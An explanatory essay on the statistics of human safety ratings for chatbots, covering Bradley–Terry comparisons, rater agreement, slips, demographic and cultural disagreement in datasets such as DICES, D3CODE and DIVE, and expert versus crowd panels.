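In the Bradley-Terry model, a score difference of 0.85 corresponds to a 70% win rate. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change any win rate. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) uses the common convention of making the scores sum to zero. A score of zero then means "average for this group", even if every model in the group is dangerous.

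*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) reported both kinds of result. Three rounds of safety training raised a chatbot's human-judged harmlessness by 238 Elo points. On the usual scale of Elo, the chess rating system, that gain means the trained model would beat the original on harmlessness in about 80% of comparisons. Raters also labeled single responses, and the share they called harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, a result that could not have been calculated from the Elo gain.

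The Bradley–Terry model attributes all disagreement between raters to random noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the model from the premises that each response has a fixed quality score and that random logistic noise disturbs each comparison. The model therefore gives every rater the same underlying scores and treats a 50–50 split as meaning that two responses are equally good, even when half the raters strongly favour each one.

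This assumption can be tested. If A beats B and B beats C, each 70% of the time, the odds multiply, and A should beat C with odds of (7/3)² to 1, or about 84% of the time. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states the general condition that the log odds around every closed loop of comparisons must sum to zero. If A beats C only 60% of the time, and the sample is large enough to rule out luck, a single scale doesn't describe the raters' choices.

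### Agreement by format

The best-known agreement figures for safety labels and for choices between two responses come from two Peking University projects. Both projects are now mainly of historical interest because the responses came from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot from 2023.

In *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers checked each response against 14 categories of harm and labeled it unsafe if it posed a risk in any of them. Crowdworkers then ranked responses to the same prompt, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. Dai and colleagues compared separate questions about safety and helpfulness with a single question about overall preference.

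| Source | Question | Raw agreement | Approximate κ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ji and colleagues | Is this response safe? | 81.68% | 0.63 |
| Ji and colleagues | Which is more harmless? | 60.91% | 0.22 |
| Ji and colleagues | Which is more helpful? | 62.39% | 0.25 |
| Dai and colleagues | Safety, asked separately | 66.53% | 0.33 |
| Dai and colleagues | Helpfulness, asked separately | 69.00% | 0.38 |
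| Dai and colleagues | Which is better overall? | 61.65% | 0.23 |

The last column is calculated from the raw figures and depends on how much agreement chance would produce. For the safety label, 55.36% of responses were unsafe, so chance agreement is 0.5536² + 0.4464² ≈ 0.51. The other rows assume that raters choose between two options and pick each equally often, which gives 0.50. If raters could also declare ties and used all three answers equally, chance agreement would drop to 0.33, and 60.91% would correspond to a κ of 0.41 instead of 0.22. Raw percentages from studies with different answer options are therefore not comparable.

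Even at 0.41, choices produced less agreement than labels in BeaverTails. The gap is larger than it looks, because the rules required crowdworkers to rank every harmless response above every harmful one, and they could see the labels. If a fifth of the pairs contained one harmless and one harmful response, and everyone followed the rule on those, raters agreed on about 51% of the rest, which is roughly what chance would produce. Many of the remaining pairs probably contained responses too similar to rank, so the low agreement may reflect the difficulty of the pairs as much as the choice format.

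Newer studies also show weaker agreement on choices, although they differ in too many ways to compare directly. In Tang and colleagues' study, experts labeled phone agents' actions and reached a κ of about 0.78 on representative cases. In Manoranjan and colleagues' study, three crowdworkers compared each of 50 pairs, and κ was 0.48 for helpfulness and at most 0.4 for harmlessness.

*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) shows that some of the disagreement is over whether to call a tie. Five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers for general quality and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47, after the researchers dropped a sixth who agreed less with the rest. In 63% of disagreements, one annotator called a tie and the other chose an answer. When both chose an answer, κ averaged 0.68. Without a tie option, annotators who saw no difference would have had to guess.

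### How random slips shrink a win rate

Guesses and careless clicks pull a win rate towards one half. Let w be the share of comparisons in which a careful rater would choose A, and let e now be the chance that a slip reverses the choice. A receives a vote if the careful choice is A and no slip occurs, or if the careful choice is B and a slip does occur:

observed win rate = w(1 − e) + (1 − w)e = e + (1 − 2e)w.

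With a true win rate of 70% and e = 0.2, the observed rate is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 62%, so the lead over 50% shrinks from 20 points to 12. Collecting more comparisons doesn't correct this, because the estimate converges to 62%.

An evaluator who knows e can calculate w as (observed − e) / (1 − 2e). To estimate e, the evaluator can ask the same raters to judge the same pairs again. If slips are independent, a rater with e = 0.2 repeats their answer 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

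Estimating e from disagreement between different raters is cheaper but unreliable, because raters can disagree without anyone slipping. Suppose nobody ever slips, and on every pair 20% of people sincerely prefer the response that the other 80% reject. Two random raters again agree 68% of the time, and if the majority favours A on 70% of pairs, the observed win rate is again 62%. Here 62% is the correct share of people's choices that go to A, and changing it to 70% would erase the minority's opinions. No formula based on e can remove stable differences between raters, because they aren't errors.

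The formula also fails when mistakes favour one side. Suppose raters skim 40% of the pairs and always pick B in those because its format is more familiar. If A should win 70% of comparisons, it then wins only 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* shows that a Bradley–Terry fit to such comparisons can reverse the ranking that raters would have produced with full attention.

### When a mild majority outvotes a serious objection

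*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data, such as who the rater is. In its example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from its users' choices. Most users are well off and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to stop mentioning the grant, and the students who need it lose far more than the others gain.

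The same thing can happen in a safety comparison. Response A contains the coded insult from the previous section, and response B contains a mild swear word. Of 100 raters, 20 recognise the insult. Their harm ratings, from 0 to 10, are:

| | Response A | Response B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 raters who miss the insult | 0 | 1 |
| 20 raters who recognise it | 9 | 1 |
| Average | 1.8 | 1.0 |

Asked which response is safer, 80% choose A, although its average harm is nearly twice as high.

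No statistical method can fix this using the votes alone. If the 20 raters had given A a harm rating of 2 instead of 9, its average rating would be 0.4, lower than B's, but the votes would still be 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even with unlimited comparisons, no algorithm can always recover the order of the average ratings.

They also prove that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average share of votes against the others. A response's rank can therefore depend on which other responses are in the pool. The ranking matches the average ratings if raters' deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response. The insult example doesn't meet that condition, because opinions vary enormously about A and not at all about B.

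Averages also have a weakness, because one group with extreme views can dominate them. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such a group could be dangerous. In the insult example, however, single-response labels can reveal the objection without a harm scale. If the 20 raters who recognise the insult would flag A and nobody would flag B, the flag probabilities are 0.20 and 0.

Hidden context can also include the question a rater was answering. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models, programs that predict which responses people prefer, on choices about helpfulness, choices about harmlessness, or a mix of the two. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. The model trained on harmlessness choices scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 25.1% for the model trained on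 the mix. When raters are asked only which response is "better", they may each weigh helpfulness against harmlessness in their own way.

### What people disagree about when they compare

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets of ordinary chatbot requests. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both responses in each of 12,000 pairs, and the researchers inferred preferences from the scores. They called a pair diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. They found that 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging.

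The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories, grouped into four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages overlap.

| Class | Categories | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
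| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| | One complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Factual mistakes, garbled output | 14% | 24% |

Most of these are differences in taste or interpretation, which the Bradley–Terry model treats as noise. The study then tested whether reward models can be used to identify pairs of responses that raters disagree about. A small gap between the two responses' scores should indicate a contested pair. The study measured the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair is ranked as more contested than a randomly chosen other pair, where guessing gives 0.5. Bradley–Terry models trained on majority votes scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, and training on every individual vote didn't help. Models that predicted a spread of scores for each response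 did better, scoring 0.615 and 0.648.

LLM judges, language models that stand in for human raters, were just as decisive when people disagreed as when they agreed. On MultiPref, one picked a winner in 73.1% of pairs where people agreed and 73.8% of pairs where they disagreed. When people were split between a response that complied and one that refused, the judge favoured compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18% of the time. A model trained to refuse whenever some people consider a request unsafe would therefore lose points.

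Removing contested prompts from a safety evaluation would be a mistake, although Zhang and colleagues recommend it for benchmarks of general ability. Of the 50 prompts their method ranked most divisive in one benchmark, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and those are the cases where people dispute what is safe.

### Surface features that change the winner

Annotators in both datasets judged overall quality or helpfulness, so length and format might matter less when the question is about safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested this for LLM judges, using 576 safety prompts and 2,303 pairs of responses, each also compared by three people. They gave the pairs to 11 judges after altering them in ways that shouldn't affect safety: adding an apology, a fake source or a friendly offer of further help, making the text longer by rewording it, or swapping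 the order of the responses.

In one test, each judge compared a response with an altered copy of itself, so the right answer was always a tie. One response consisted of tweets claiming that chemtrails are real, and its altered copy gave the same tweets after an apology and a refusal. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic copies by a net 97 percentage points, Command R disfavoured them by a net 49, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

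The effects were smaller in realistic comparisons between two models. An apology moved a model's win rate by up to 15 points and the order of presentation by up to 29, while extra length moved it by less than 2.5. A 15-point shift is bigger than many differences that developers would report as progress. These automated judges date from 2024, so current ones may be less susceptible, and the experiment didn't test whether the same features influence people. Judges that agreed more with human raters weren't reliably more resistant.

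Randomising the order of each pair prevents either model from benefiting from its position, but position bias still pulls the measured result toward 50%. If a judge ignores the content of 40% of pairs and picks whichever response comes first, random order turns those choices into coin flips, which is equivalent to e = 0.2, and a true 70% again becomes 62%. Randomisation can't remove the effect of an apology, because the apology is part of the response.

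### Getting an error rate from comparisons

An evaluator can keep the pairwise format and still have a zero point by comparing every response with a fixed reference, a response to the same prompt that experts consider barely acceptable. The share of responses that lose to the reference estimates the violation rate. In training, Dai and colleagues use an imaginary reference that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a score of zero. They use separate safety labels to decide which side of the border each real response is on. Real references are laborious to write, and rater slips badly distort the estimate when violations are rare. With a true violation rate of 2% and e = 0.2, 21.2% of responses would lose.

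Another method is to let raters reject both responses. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add this option to a model like Bradley–Terry and set the score of "reject all" to zero. A response's score is then

ln(probability of choosing the response / probability of rejecting all),

so a positive score means that raters choose the response more often than they reject everything on offer. Rho and Lee point out that the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset already had a label for pairs in which neither response was valid, but its creators removed those pairs before training. A safety evaluator should keep them, since they contain the clearest failures.

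Only adding a "both unsafe" option leaves the violation rate very uncertain. If raters use it for 10% of pairs and pick a winner in the rest, the rejected responses might all be safe or all be unsafe, so the violation rate could be anywhere from 10% to 55%. Raters need four options: both safe, both unsafe, only the first safe, or only the second safe. The violation rate is then the share of pairs with two unsafe responses plus half the share with exactly one. If those shares are 3% and 8%, the rate is 7%.

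Those four options amount to labeling each response separately, which is the simplest solution. The evaluator can still ask afterwards which response is safer, preferably using different raters who haven't seen the labels, so that the choices provide an independent check. Labels can also record some of the differences that comparisons capture well. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a successor to BeaverTails, grades unsafe responses as minor, moderate or severe, which is often enough to tell which of two is worse.

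## Choosing whose ratings count

A response's flag probability is defined only for a particular population of raters, which the evaluator has to choose. Suppose members of group A flag 4% of a model's responses on average and members of group B flag 10%. If 80% of the raters come from A and 20% from B, the graded violation rate is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 10% = 5.2%. If half come from each group, it is 7%. Hiring more raters makes both figures more precise but doesn't bring them closer together, because each is correct for a different population.

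The choice of rater pool can also change whether a single response counts as an error. If 40% of group A raters and 70% of group B raters would flag a response, the probability p that a rater flags it is 0.46 in the first pool and 0.55 in the second. Under the majority definition, it is an error only in the second pool.

### Correcting the mix afterwards

An evaluator whose pool has the wrong mix can reweight it. If r is a group's violation rate and W is the group's share of the target population, the corrected rate is

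W_A × r_A + W_B × r_B.

This is the same as multiplying each vote by the group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. If the pool is split evenly between A and B but the population is split 80/20, each vote from A counts 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times and each vote from B counts 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times, which lowers the rate from 7% to 5.2%. Under the majority or threshold definition, the evaluator has to weight the votes on each response before applying the cutoff, so this works only if someone kept the individual votes.

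Reweighting assumes that each group's raters flag at the same rate as that group's members in the target population, which may not be true. If B's raters are content moderators used to nasty text and flag only 6% of responses, the corrected rate is 4.4%, which is 0.8 percentage points too low, and weighting by group can't fix that. Weighting by age and gender also can't correct for a trait nobody recorded, such as religion.

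A pool can have the right share of women and the right share of South Asian raters but too few South Asian women. Weighting each combination of traits separately fixes this, but the number of combinations grows quickly with each added trait, and some will have very few raters. If a group makes up 20% of the population but only 2 of 100 raters, each of their ratings counts ten times, and those two people determine a fifth of the result. Weighting cannot correct for a group with no raters.

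### What DICES found

Much of the evidence on chatbots comes from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), which presents a two-part dataset built to study disagreement about safety. People tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies in conversations of up to five turns, and raters then judged its last reply.

| | DICES-350 | DICES-990 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | 350 | 990 |
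| Raters recruited | 123 | 173 |
| Raters removed for low quality | 19 | 13 |
| Location of raters | US | US and India |
| Ratings per conversation | 104 after removals | 60–70 |
| Safety questions | 16 | 24 |

Every rater in the smaller part judged all 350 conversations, so differences between groups can't come from one group having seen worse conversations. The researchers aimed for ten raters in each of 12 combinations of age and ethnicity. They ended up with a fairly even spread across ethnicities but too many young people, as 49 of the 104 raters belonged to Generation Z.

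Later papers give different numbers of raters for DICES-350. Some cite 123, which counts everyone recruited, and others cite 104, which counts those left after removals. Some cite 112, which matches neither count. The difference matters to anyone reusing the data, because the full set of 43,050 ratings includes those from the removed raters, some of whom gave every conversation the same label.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analyses both parts together and describes the filtering in more detail. The researchers flagged raters who worked too fast, repeated one answer, or disagreed with other raters unusually often. The last of these criteria is risky in a study of disagreement, since it can remove sincere dissenters along with careless raters. The researchers inspected each flagged rater's answers by hand before removing anyone.

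A rating counted as "unsafe" if the rater answered "yes" to any of the safety questions. These covered political stances and product endorsements as well as harm, bias and misinformation, so the label is broad. In DICES-350, 33% of ratings were "unsafe", just over 60% were "safe" and 6% were "unsure".

Changing the mix of raters can change the majority verdict on a conversation. In one example, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot responds enthusiastically. Of the 104 raters, 61 (59%) called this unsafe, including 70% of the 23 Black raters but 36% of the 25 White raters. These figures imply that about 66% of the raters who were not White called it unsafe. In a population that is 60% White, roughly like the United States, p would be about 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.66 = 0.48, and the majority verdict would change from unsafe to safe. Homan and colleagues chose this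 conversation as an illustration, so the gap is probably larger than usual.

To look for general patterns, they fitted multilevel models to about 101,000 ratings from 252 people. A multilevel model gives each rater and each conversation its own adjustment, which makes it harder to mistake a few harsh raters for a difference between groups. The results were:

- Age had a clear effect, with younger raters calling more conversations unsafe. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction, but its plots and discussion agree on this one.)
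- Gender alone probably had some effect, but the model gave only a 38% chance that it was large.
- Ethnicity alone had no clear effect once the other traits were held constant.
- Ethnicity and gender together did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to withhold a "safe" label, and East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to choose "unsafe".

An evaluator who checked one trait at a time would miss the combined effect of ethnicity and gender, because the South Asian and East Asian women differ in opposite directions. The evidence for some of the other interactions is much weaker. Indigenous raters without a college education were an estimated 3.12 times more likely than White raters to call content unsafe, but the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, and the study had only ten Indigenous raters in total.

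Homan and colleagues conclude that demographics play "a powerful role", which I think is too strong for these results. The interactions barely improved the model's predictions. Demographics and the phase of data collection together accounted for about 28% of the variation in the model, or 30% with interactions. But phase was associated with the largest differences, and the last phase used different conversations, more of which were unsafe.

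Aroyo and colleagues list several limits of their own. There are only 1,340 conversations and a handful of demographic categories. They can't fully separate sincere differences of belief from slips, poor task design and confusing conversations. They also leave open how many raters an ordinary evaluation needs, a question that later researchers have studied by simulating smaller panels from these ratings. (Others have used the ratings to test automated judges.)

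### How much group membership explains

Raters differ in severity, and a natural measure of how much group membership matters is the share of those differences it explains. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) estimated this share for eight datasets, the only ones they found that recorded both demographics and geography. They sorted raters into cultural zones, sets of countries with similar values and histories, based largely on the World Values Survey.

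The datasets include DICES-990, D3CODE (social media comments rated in 21 countries) and DIVE (AI-generated images). The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

| Dataset | Explained by demographics | Explained by cultural zone | Explained by both | Left between individuals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DICES-990 | 7.4% | 7.6% | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| DIVE | 8.9% | 2.6% | 8.7% | 91.3% |
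| D3CODE | 0.8% | 5.2% | 5.6% | 94.4% |

(The DIVE figure for both is slightly below the one for demographics because this measure can fall when a predictor adds nothing. D3CODE didn't record ethnicity, which may explain its low demographic figure.)

So most differences in severity are between people of the same group, and a rater's age, gender, ethnicity and country are weak predictors of how harsh that rater will be. The mix of raters still matters, because averaging over a large pool cancels out individual differences but not differences between groups. Suppose groups A and B again have average flag rates of 4% and 10%, and individual raters within each group vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. In an even pool, group membership explains 3² / (3² + 10²) ≈ 8% of the variance between raters, about as much as demographics do in DIVE. Yet moving from an 80/20 pool to an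 even one still raises the violation rate from 5.2% to 7%.

The measure also covers only overall severity. If two groups flag the same number of responses but completely different ones, group membership explains none of the variance in severity. Finding such differences requires comparing the groups' ratings of individual responses, as in the studies below.

### Comments from 21 countries

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) collected offensiveness ratings of 4,554 English-language comments from 4,309 people in eight world regions. Each person rated 40 comments on a five-point scale, and each comment got at least three ratings per region. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), which uses the same data, reports significant differences between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions.

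With thousands of raters, even small differences are statistically significant. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, raters from the same region scored only 0.09 to 0.14 with each other and 0.09 to 0.11 with everyone else. North Americans agreed with each other about 1.3 times as much as with outsiders, while raters from the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries) agreed with each other no more than with outsiders. The researchers picked many of the comments because they were likely to divide people, so agreement on ordinary text would be higher.

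The researchers also grouped raters into six clusters by their answers to a questionnaire about moral values. One cluster had the highest internal agreement of any group in the study (0.18), but another had the lowest (0.07), and its members agreed more with outsiders than with each other. Moral values are therefore not a reliable substitute for region when recruiting a panel, although they may be worth recording.

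### Images, and what carries over to text

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) created DIVE in *Whose View of Safety?* by recruiting 637 people in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities. Together they rated 1,000 pairs of a prompt and the image a model produced from it, and each pair received 20 to 30 or more ratings.

The average differences between groups were small. A randomly drawn woman's harm score was higher than a randomly drawn man's with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. The largest difference between ethnicities was between Black and White raters, with a probability of 0.57 that the Black rater's score was higher. The difference between Generation Z and Generation X was negligible, with a probability of 0.503. Overall agreement between raters was 0.24.

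Small average differences between groups still changed whether some images were flagged. The researchers repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, and looked for images that the group's panel would probably flag and the other panel would pass. Of the 450 images that concerned bias, there were 24 to 28 such images (about 5–6%) for each of the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups. For women, there were 9 to 14 in each of the three categories of bias, violence and sexual content.

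The exact figures shouldn't be applied to chatbots. Images can shock people in ways that text doesn't, and Rastogi and colleagues can't separate reactions to the image from reactions to the prompt. Ethnic differences are probably concentrated in bias content for chatbots too, since regions in D3CODE also disagreed most about comments that mention social groups. The effect of question wording may also carry over. When raters judged how harmful others would find an image, instead of how harmful they found it themselves, the figure for women over men fell from 0.55 to 0.52. An evaluator who wants to detect group differences should ask raters for their own view.

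### Responses that only one culture flags

Saakyan and colleagues also split countries into four cultural quadrants using two scales, traditional to secular values and survival to self-expression values. They then looked for items that a majority would flag in only one quadrant. In most datasets, these made up roughly 10% of items. An evaluator who left out the relevant quadrant would label them safe. DICES-990 had raters from two quadrants, and 107 of its 130 such conversations were rated unsafe only by the more traditional quadrant.

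The 10% figure depends heavily on the method, which labeled an item culturally sensitive if its estimated probability of being unsafe to exactly one quadrant exceeded 0.5. Raising that cutoff to 0.7 reduces the share to about 3%. On graded scales, any score above "completely safe" counted as unsafe. The method also accepted as few as three votes from a quadrant. If two quadrants supply three raters each, and every rater flags a response with probability 0.5, the quadrants do not differ, but by my calculation the method would still label the response culturally sensitive 22% of the time. Small samples are less of a concern for DICES-990, which has about 52 usable ratings per conversation. Its share was 13.1%.

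Saakyan and colleagues describe their results as rough and acknowledge that country is a crude stand-in for culture. I take from this study that a panel from one country will miss some content that people elsewhere find unsafe, but I wouldn't rely on the exact percentage.

### Whether a high score means the same thing

Groups of raters can also use the same scale differently. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, asked whether items that a group scores as more harmful are also more likely to be unsafe according to some reference label. For instance, if 20% of the items a group scored 1 are unsafe by the reference label, and 60% of those it scored 3 are, the group's scores track severity. If both figures are 40%, a 3 from that group indicates no more harm than a 1, at least by that reference.

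Mishra and colleagues tested this on DIVE using two reference standards. Latinx and East Asian groups tracked severity least well when compared with raters trained on written guidelines, but Black groups tracked it least well when compared with the rest of the crowd. Because a group that looks unreliable by one standard can look fine by another, the researchers warn against using their metrics to exclude groups. They don't split the variance between groups and individuals, but the estimate above for DIVE, which attributes about 9% to demographics, applies to the same ratings.

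The study recommends choosing the most responsive raters within each group. This could improve data quality, but it could also fill every group with people who already agree with the reference. An evaluator who screens raters against the company's guidelines learns little from finding that every group accepts those guidelines.

### Experts, the public or the people affected

Experts are the right choice when the standard definition applies, as with the methotrexate dose, but their labels can differ a lot from the public's. In DICES-350, the expert label and the crowd's majority disagreed on 34% of conversations. Only the experts called the conversation unsafe in 30% of cases, and only the crowd did in 4%, so the experts' violation rate was 26 percentage points higher. These experts were in-house staff who also write rating guidelines, so their labels show whether a reply breaks the company's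 rules, which may not be what users care about. Homan, Serapio-García and Taylor (2023), in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, make a similar point about the same conversations, that who defines safety and who judges it can change the conclusion. Experts sometimes disagree with each other too, as the clinicians who rated mental-health responses for OpenAI did.

Experts can also miss harms that the public notices. Rastogi and colleagues found that trained policy raters passed many bias-related images that a diverse crowd considered harmful. This is partly because the researchers prioritized images that only one or two of five policy raters had called unsafe, so the sample was bound to include many that the majority had passed. But two automated safety filters also missed many of the bias images, which suggests that the experts' misses are at least partly real.

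A public sample is the right choice for a claim about how often ordinary users would object. Its raters will miss dangers that take special knowledge to recognise, and they are rarely representative of the public. D3CODE's raters were members of online panels who reported good English. Excluding some answers can also skew the sample. In D3CODE, women and people over 50 more often said they didn't understand a comment, and the researchers left those answers out of their main analysis.

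The case for asking affected groups is that a general panel can outvote the people a response would hurt. Google Research's *Building AI for the pluralistic society* reports that majority labels matched Black annotators' labels significantly less well than those of others. But members of a group also differ widely among themselves, as the variance figures above confirm, so five of them can't represent the rest. Raters from these groups would also have to read a lot of abuse aimed at them, so an evaluator should let them skip items, as DIVE did by hiding each image until the rater chose to see it.

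Davani and colleagues caution against treating one culture's labels as more correct than another's. That caution is sensible for judgments of offensiveness, but not for questions with a right answer, such as whether a coded phrase refers to a particular group. An evaluator can use all three kinds of panel, provided that they calculate a separate violation rate for each.

### One average or a rate for each group

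An evaluator should report a rate for each group when the differences could change a decision. If the release limit is 6%, the model in the first example passes at 5.2%, although members of group B would flag 10% of its responses. Separate rates are also useful when nobody knows who will use the model, because readers can weight them by whatever population shares they choose, which they can't do with only the average. If the groups differ mainly on one kind of content, such as bias, the evaluator should break the rates down by content as well.

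However, rates measured from small groups are imprecise. Suppose again that raters within a group vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that 20 of 100 raters belong to B. The standard error of B's rate is at least 10/√20 ≈ 2.2 points, so a measured 10% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5.6% to 14.4%. Having the same 20 people rate more responses can't lower this minimum, because it comes from which 20 people were hired.

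Recruiting 50 raters from each group makes the estimate for B much more precise, reducing its standard error to 1.4 points. The overall rate becomes only slightly less precise. After reweighting to an 80/20 population, its standard error is about 1.2 points, compared with 1.0 for a pool that was 80/20 from the start.

Splitting raters into many groups also produces false positives. With 30 groups and the usual 5% significance level, one or two will look unusual by chance. Rastogi and colleagues corrected for this when they tested whether members of a group agreed with one another more than with outsiders. Among the broad groups and two-trait combinations they tested, only Black raters as a whole, Black millennials and Black members of Generation Z still showed a significant difference after the correction.

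Merging small groups of raters gives a larger sample but can make the result meaningless. To protect anonymity, Homan and colleagues combined four Middle Eastern or North African raters with two who gave no ethnicity and one who chose "other". The model estimated that these seven people were 2.6 times more likely than White raters to withhold a "safe" label, but this estimate doesn't describe any population.

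## Finding out why the raters disagree

Group membership explains only a small part of the differences in rater severity. If six raters flag a response and four pass it, the evaluator needs to know why, because each cause of disagreement has a different remedy.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slip or misread task | A rater judges the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply | Clearer instructions, shorter sessions, quality checks |
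| Ambiguous policy | The policy bans "offensive language", and the response quotes a slur to explain its history | Rewrite the policy |
| Missing context or expertise | Nine of ten raters don't know that methotrexate is a weekly drug | Supply the fact or hire someone who knows it |
| Difference in values | Raters agree on what the lock-picking answer contains but not on whether it is acceptable | Make an open decision, or report the split |

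A remedy that doesn't match the cause of the disagreement does damage. Extra training can push a rater into dropping a sincere objection, and treating every vote as a valid opinion preserves mistaken clicks. The causes also overlap. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* gives the example of a policy that asks a model to encourage freedom, equality and brotherhood. The wording is ambiguous, but anyone who makes it more precise has to choose whose idea of freedom counts.

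An evaluator should check for missing labels before looking for other causes of disagreement. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), one annotator seemed to disagree badly with the other two but had labeled only 184 of 1,677 items with a core emotion. Agreement scores were roughly five times higher on those items alone.

### Inferring each rater's own rules

Asking raters to explain every label is expensive, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* therefore infers each rater's rules from the labels alone. Applied to the DICES-350 conversations, the method works as follows:

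1. The researchers list concepts that might matter for safety, including things the user or the chatbot does, such as "model: changing the subject".
2. A language model marks which concepts appear in each conversation. The marks are supposed to be factual, so that they don't prejudge what is harmful.
3. An algorithm finds a short set of rules that reproduces one rater's labels as well as possible. A rule is a concept or a combination of concepts, and a conversation counts as unsafe if it matches any rule. Otherwise it counts as safe.
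4. The researchers fit rules to the experts' labels in the same way. Rules that appear only in the rater's set show where the rater departs from the experts.

They first tried the method on language models acting as annotators. They told one model to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the inferred rules correctly showed the difference. With five ordinary models as annotators, the rules matched 71–83% of labels on two datasets. But the rules caught only 47–78% of the responses that the annotator had called unsafe, so they leave out a lot of what annotators object to.

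The human labels in DICES-350 showed these patterns:

- *Misread task.* Some raters flagged conversations in which the user was harmful but the chatbot's reply was safe, although the task was to judge the reply.
- *Ambiguous policy, deflection.* Some raters flagged replies that changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts called these replies safe.
- *Ambiguous policy, follow-up questions.* Some raters flagged replies that asked a question about a harmful topic, which can invite the user to continue.
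- *Difference in values.* A user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot talked warmly about nature before asking, "Have you seen Mount Everest?" Millennials were more likely than older raters to call this unsafe.

The Mount Everest reply is also a deflection. The paper treats objections to deflection as a sign of ambiguity when individuals differ from the experts, but as a sign of different values when age groups differ from each other. The labels don't show which explanation is right, but an evaluator could find out by adding a sentence about deflection to the policy and asking the same people to rate again. Similarly, a rater who seems to have judged the user's message may have understood the task and believe that a chatbot shouldn't be friendly to someone with harmful intentions. The researchers acknowledge that their method shows what annotators disagree about, not why.

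The study also included the 19 raters whom the dataset's creators had removed for low quality, so some of the inferred rules may describe careless clicking. The rules can't contain exceptions either. To describe a rater who flags slurs unless the response quotes them for education, the method would need a separate concept for non-educational use, which someone would have to think of in advance. I would use the method to decide which raters to talk to and what to ask them.

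### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, make the strongest case that careful experts can disagree on principle. They wrote mental-health prompts of varying severity and collected 360 responses, 90 each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes reviewing the rating scales and discussing practice examples. Each then independently rated every response on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model produced it.

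| Factor | Single-rater ICC | Krippendorff's α | Rater A's mean | Rater B's mean | Rater C's mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
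| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every factor has an ICC well below 0.40, the cutoff for "poor" under a common guideline. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the ICCs only to between 0.223 and 0.556.

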